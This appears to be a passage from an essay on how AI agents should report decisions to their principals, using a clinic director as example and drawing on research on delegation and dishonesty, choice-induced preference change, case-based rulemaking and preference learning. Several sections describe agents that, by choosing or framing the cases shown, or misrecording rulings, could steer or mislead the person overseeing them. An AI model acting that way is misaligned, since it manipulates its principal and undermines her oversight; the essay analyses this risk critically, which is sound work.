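Few people seem to want a full account of what an agent does. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, Shome, Krishnan and Das (2026) watched 31 newcomers try two commercial agents, one of which typically produced a detailed log of its actions. One of the five main problems they identified was an overwhelming amount of communication. A complete log may therefore be a poor way to get a principal to look at decisions, even though it contains all of them.

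People want to see some decisions. In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), 20 students used a general-purpose agent for five tasks. They mostly rated its work as successful, yet many were uncomfortable that it had acted without their permission. When it sent an email, all 20 named the lack of a confirmation step as the riskiest part of the task. One student said they might have wanted to add or remove something. Some of the 289 adults surveyed for *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* would also let an agent do much of the work but wanted to keep oversight or the final decision. A short list of important decisions, shown before the agent acts, would suit these people better than a full log or no report at all.

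### Setting a goal to avoid the choice

Some principals may prefer not to see the concrete decisions made for them. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (*Nature*, 2025), Köbis and colleagues paid people more for reporting higher die rolls. About 95 percent were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. Others delegated the reporting to a machine. About three quarters of those who had to write explicit rules for what it should report after each roll were honest. Some delegators only set a goal, by choosing a point between accuracy and profit, and fewer than one in six of them chose full honesty.

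Someone who writes "if the die shows two, report six" has to spell out the lie, while someone who moves a dial towards profit can leave that to the machine. The dial may also account for part of the difference because a middle setting looks like a sensible compromise but still involves some cheating. Ignorance of the tradeoff can't explain the result, though, because everyone knew that honest reports could cost them money.

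The objection to governing by goals assumes that principals leave their aims incomplete because they haven't yet seen specific cases. In this experiment, a vague goal let people profit from a decision that most of them wouldn't have made openly. The director might have a similar reason to keep "Shorten waiting times" vague. If her agents drop patients who miss one phone call, the list gets shorter, and she never has to approve the practice. Sampling and better questions won't help much if she would rather not know. Requiring her to write explicit rules might, because she would have to say, before the agents called anyone, what should happen to a patient who doesn't answer.

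## Can looking at concrete decisions make goals worse?

Suppose the clinic director writes rules for her agents, reads ten of their bookings a month later and changes one of the rules. The change may not be an improvement, although it counts as one in the objection to governing by goals. She may prefer the new rule only because she has already made a decision that fits it. The ten bookings may also have been unusual, or her agents may have chosen and described them in a way that favoured one answer.

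### Coming to like what you chose

In a 1956 experiment by the psychologist Jack Brehm, people rated a set of items and chose between two that they had rated similarly. When they rated the items again, they rated the chosen one higher and the rejected one lower. Psychologists usually attribute this to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their thoughts conflict with what they have done. If that is right, a director who gives a slot to a hip patient may come to care more about long waits only because this makes her feel better about her decision.

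Chen and Risen (2010), in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, argue that Brehm's method can produce this result even if nobody's preferences change, because a choice also reveals what the person already preferred. As an example, they cite an experiment in which four-year-olds chose between two of three stickers they had seemed to like equally, then between the rejected one and the third. The children picked the rejected sticker only 37 percent of the time. The researchers had expected 50 percent if rejecting a sticker didn't change how much a child liked it.

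But 50 percent was the wrong figure. Someone can rank an apple, a banana and a cherry in six orders. If she chooses the apple over the banana, only three of those orders are still likely: apple-banana-cherry, apple-cherry-banana and cherry-apple-banana. The cherry beats the banana in two of the three, so she should pick the banana over the cherry only about a third of the time, even if her tastes never change.

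Chen and Risen prove a more general theorem about experiments in which people rank items, choose between two of them and rank them all again. Let *d* be the gap between the two items in the first ranking, and *D* the gap in the second, counted in favour of the item that was ahead at first. The proof runs roughly as follows:

1. Rankings are noisy. If preferences stay fixed, *D* is sometimes larger than *d* and sometimes smaller, but it averages *d*.
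2. People who choose the item they first ranked higher probably like it more, relative to the other item, than people who choose the lower one. So *D* averages more than *d* among people who choose the higher item, and less than *d* among people who choose the lower one.
3. Researchers count a wider gap as a shift towards the higher item and a narrower gap as a shift towards the lower one. So everyone seems, on average, to have shifted towards whatever they chose.

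Alós-Ferrer and Shi, in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, reply that the theorem is mathematically incorrect as stated, though they partly recover it. For example, Step 1 can fail because an item may rank high in the first ranking partly by luck and then drop back.

Chen and Risen's experiments don't depend on the theorem. In one, 80 students ranked 15 art prints twice and chose between the prints they had first ranked seventh and ninth. Half made this choice before the second ranking and half after it. Among those who chose before, the chosen and rejected prints moved apart by 2.20 places. Among those who chose after, the prints they went on to choose and reject had already moved apart by 1.75 places, which choosing could not have caused. The difference between the groups wasn't statistically significant. In another experiment, 100 students knew they would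 receive the print they chose. The prints moved apart by 1.94 places among those who chose before the second ranking and 0.94 among those who chose after, a difference just short of significance. Choosing might account for about half of the shift in that experiment and much less in the first.

Other researchers have used choices that reveal nothing about the person. In one "blind choice" experiment, people thought they were choosing between two holiday destinations whose names had flashed up too briefly to read, but the screen had shown only meaningless symbols. Afterwards, they gave the destination they believed they had chosen a higher rating than before. When a computer chose for them, their ratings didn't change. Alós-Ferrer and Shi cite blind choice as a design that should avoid the alleged flaw. *Choice both affects and reflects preferences* (2014) states the most plausible view in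 its title.

Choices also seem to change preferences most often when those preferences were weak or uncertain to begin with, according to research reviewed in *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026). The director's preferences are probably weakest where her instruction leaves things open, so the decisions meant to teach her the most are also the most likely to change what she wants. The holiday experiment suggests that she might avoid some of this by reading what her agents decided before she decides similar cases herself.

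### Defending a choice you didn't make

People can even become attached to an option they rejected if somebody secretly swaps it for the one they chose. In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. In some trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph and asked why the person had chosen it. People noticed the switch at the time in only 13 percent of these trials. Including trials in which people said afterwards that they had noticed something raised the figure to about a quarter. Some people justified their choice by mentioning features, such as earrings, that only the rejected woman had.

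The same group later had people choose between the pairs a second time. People who had received the wrong photograph without noticing became more likely to choose that face and rated it more highly. Chen and Risen's criticism can't explain this result, because these people had originally preferred the other face and should have chosen it again if their preferences had stayed fixed.

An agent that keeps a record of the director's rulings could have a similar effect by mistake. Suppose it records one wrongly and later reminds her, "In March you put the urgent patients first." She might defend a ruling she never made, and then follow it. She would probably notice an error about a patient she had thought hard about, but she is less likely to remember one approval among hundreds. If she had written down her reasons, she could check the record against them.

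### One memorable case

Deciding a case may lead the director to write a bad rule even if it doesn't change her preferences. Judges often create rules for many future cases while deciding a single dispute, and Schauer (2006) argues in *Do Cases Make Bad Law?* that this often makes it harder for them to see what a rule would do. Lawyers have traditionally thought it helps, because the judge has real people in court. But people tend to treat whatever comes easily to mind as typical, so they overestimate the risk of a hurricane if there was one last week. Judges also want to do right by the people in front of them, and may choose the rule that most directly achieves this even if it will produce worse decisions later.

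One of Schauer's examples is *New York Times v. Sullivan*, a 1964 case in which a public official in Alabama had sued the newspaper for libel. The US Supreme Court saw a powerful official using the courts against supporters of the civil rights movement. It ruled that public officials can win such cases only if they prove "actual malice", meaning that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored whether it was. No other country adopted that rule in the next forty years. Schauer claims that the same judges would almost certainly have written a different rule if they had considered libel in general, though he doesn't claim that the rule is wrong. In another of his examples, the Court set standards for expert evidence while considering an expert who blamed the manufacturer for the failure of a bald, badly repaired tyre. The Court had no serious data on how common such dubious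 experts were. Schauer admits that his examples may themselves be unrepresentative.

A related problem is that people who see only a rule's mistakes will want to change it, even if it gives the right answer 99 percent of the time. Suppose the clinic makes 10,000 bookings a year and its rule gets 100 of them wrong. The director reads about some of the failures and writes an exception that prevents half of them. If the exception also spoils 1 percent of the 9,900 good bookings, it causes 99 new mistakes, and the total rises from 100 to 149. She would see the benefit in the cases she reviews, but not the harm. A filter that sends her only unusual bookings helps her find tradeoffs she didn't foresee, but it also makes this mistake more likely.

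### Do many cases correct one another?

Defenders of judge-made law reply that it "works itself pure", because later cases expose the faults in earlier rules. Schauer gives three reasons to doubt this. Judges tend to follow precedent even when it is mistaken. People who would clearly lose under a bad rule usually settle or don't sue, so the cases that could correct it seldom reach a court. And every correction comes from another single case, which may be just as misleading.

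Sherwin (2006), in *Judges as Rulemakers*, accepts most of this but thinks Schauer underrates the habits of traditional judges. A judge who looks up earlier decisions and compares their facts has more than one dispute in mind, and can better foresee what a rule will do. This is plausible, though Sherwin offers no data. Schauer recommends that courts decide early cases narrowly and wait for more cases before they announce a broad rule. Schauer also doesn't think rulemakers can solve the problem by avoiding real cases, since an imagined case can be just as unrepresentative.

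The director can follow that advice more easily than a judge can. She could let an agent make one exception for a frail patient, and wait until she has seen twenty similar patients before changing the instruction. Precedent doesn't bind her either. But she still won't hear from patients who don't know the agents passed them over.

More cases help only if they don't all mislead her in the same direction. Suppose she estimates how often a rule fails from *n* independently chosen cases. The expected square of her error is

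b² + σ²/n

where *b* is the bias from the way somebody selected the cases and σ² is the variance of a single case. Reading more cases shrinks σ²/n and leaves b² unchanged. If a rule fails in 1 percent of all bookings but in half of those that lead to complaints, then a director who reads only complaints will estimate a failure rate of about 50 percent, however many she reads. She will just become more confident in it.

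### When the agent picks the cases

The director's agents usually decide which bookings she sees and how to describe them. Della Lena, Muscillo and Pin (2026), in *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried*, model how such a selection affects what people learn about their own tastes. In the model, a provider, such as a shop or streaming service, offers a consumer bundles of goods. After each bundle, the consumer experiences

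u = α + **x**·**β** + ε

where **x** lists what was in the bundle, **β** is how much she really values each item, α is a known baseline and ε is random noise. She doesn't know **β**, so she estimates it from all her past experiences, as a statistician would.

The director can miss a mistake about what she values because she feels only a plan's total value. Suppose, with invented numbers, that she thinks Saturday appointments are worth 1 to her and text reminders 3, when she would actually value them at 3 and 1. Leaving out noise and the baseline, a plan with both gives her the 4 she expected, so she could approve a hundred such plans without discovering her mistake. A plan with Saturday appointments but no reminders would give her 3 instead of the expected 1, and she would begin to discover it.

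A provider who knows about someone's mistakes can design bundles that stop her from learning, as in this example, or even make her estimates worse. If a bundle is better than she expected because of a part she undervalued, she may give some of the credit to another part that she already overvalued. A provider who knows nothing about her tastes can still slow her learning by repeating the combinations she has met most often, while unfamiliar combinations speed it up. An agent trying to save the director's time might therefore keep her from learning by showing her typical plans.

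This is compatible with Schauer's warning about unrepresentative cases, because the two concern different questions. The director needs a random sample to judge how often a rule goes wrong. To find out what she values, she needs cases where things that usually occur together don't, even if such cases are rare. If her agents give her only one set of cases, she should know which purpose it serves.

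Della Lena and colleagues assume that consumers have fixed tastes and learn about them by making full use of their past experience. Real principals forget, and the way an agent describes a case may change what they want. The model shows that even an ideal learner can fail to learn her own tastes when someone else controls what she experiences, but it doesn't show how often AI agents cause this failure.

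### Questions instead of nudges

Koralus (2025), in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, accepts that people partly discover their values by making decisions, but worries that AI systems that help with very many decisions could narrow the criteria people use. One response is to design agents that help people think without steering them towards an answer. Koralus contrasts this with nudging, which influences people's choices through defaults and framing while leaving all the options open.

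Koralus proposes that AI systems should act like a good philosophy tutor, who raises the important questions and lets students reach their own view. The aim is a judgment that the person would keep no matter which questions they considered from an appropriate range, which Koralus calls "erotetic equilibrium". For example, someone in a hurry might usually order fish and vegetables from a delivery app, and would still do so after thinking carefully about diet and delivery times. If the app displays a large sign about today's most popular dish, the person may order that instead for fear of missing out, a reason they would reject after further thought.

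Koralus points out that asking questions isn't enough to avoid steering people, since questions can be manipulative too. Koralus therefore wants the system to seek the truth and its users to control it. But somebody still has to decide which questions are appropriate, and Koralus concedes that nobody can settle this completely. An agent that chooses the director's questions could influence her as much as one that chooses her cases. Two directors could also answer every question consistently and still disagree about hips and tumours.

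Kanwal and Tran accept that AI systems will influence what people want, and propose limits on how they do it:

- The system shouldn't create too much conflict between someone's immediate wants, practical goals, identity and values.
- The person should still endorse what happened when looking back at the end.
- The system shouldn't change the person's preferences too much or too fast.
- It shouldn't make the factual beliefs behind those preferences less accurate.
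- The less certain it is about what someone wants, the more it should keep their options open.

To limit how much a system changes preferences, Kanwal and Tran compare a person's expected preferences under the system with those under some baseline, such as minimal intervention. If Δ<sub>t</sub> is the distance between the two at time *t*, the rule is that

Δ<sub>t</sub> ≤ δ at every step, and Σ Δ<sub>t</sub> ≤ B

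where δ limits how far apart they may be at any one time and B limits the total over the whole period. Small daily influences could satisfy the limit δ and still use up B over a year.

The limits need to work together because a system that changed the director enough could make her approve of the change afterwards, so her endorsement alone would be weak evidence that the change was good. But a cap on influence also rules out large improvements. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that intervention may be justified when someone's existing preferences reflect addiction or discrimination, and that their framework doesn't settle which changes count as improvements. The framework also requires a baseline, which is hard to estimate for a director whose agents have handled her bookings for years.

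### Telling a better goal from a different one

The director can still test a new rule before she adopts it. As with the fifteen patients, she could have a second agent describe the same bookings differently and see whether she still wants the change. But a rule she wants under every description can still be a poor one if all the descriptions leave out the same option, such as opening on Saturdays.

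She could also try the old and new rules on a random sample of bookings she hasn't seen, and judge the results without knowing which rule produced which. This would reveal an exception that improves a few memorable cases but makes many ordinary ones worse. It would probably miss rare harms, though, and it would favour the new rule if the cases that prompted the change also shifted her standards. Judgments she recorded before the change would help her notice such a shift.

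Waiting helps with strong reactions that fade. If delay wouldn't endanger anyone, she could judge the cases again after a month without looking at her earlier answers. The women who changed their minds about anaesthesia during labour and changed back after the birth show why this helps. But an attachment to her own past decision might last longer than a month, and a real insight can fade too. If she met a patient in severe pain and understood for the first time what twelve weeks of it meant, her calmer judgment a month later could be worse.

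Finally, her agents should tell her how they picked the cases. If she wanted a new rule after reading ten failures, she may change her mind on learning that they came from 10,000 bookings. Knowing this won't always protect her, though. Schauer cites an experiment in which arbitrary numbers influenced people's answers even after researchers told them to ignore the numbers. The agents' account may also be incomplete, so she could occasionally have someone else pick ten cases by a different method and see whether she would still make the same change.

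All of these checks rely on the director's own judgment. They can show that she would keep a new rule under many conditions, but not that the rule is fair to the patients who wait longer because of it.
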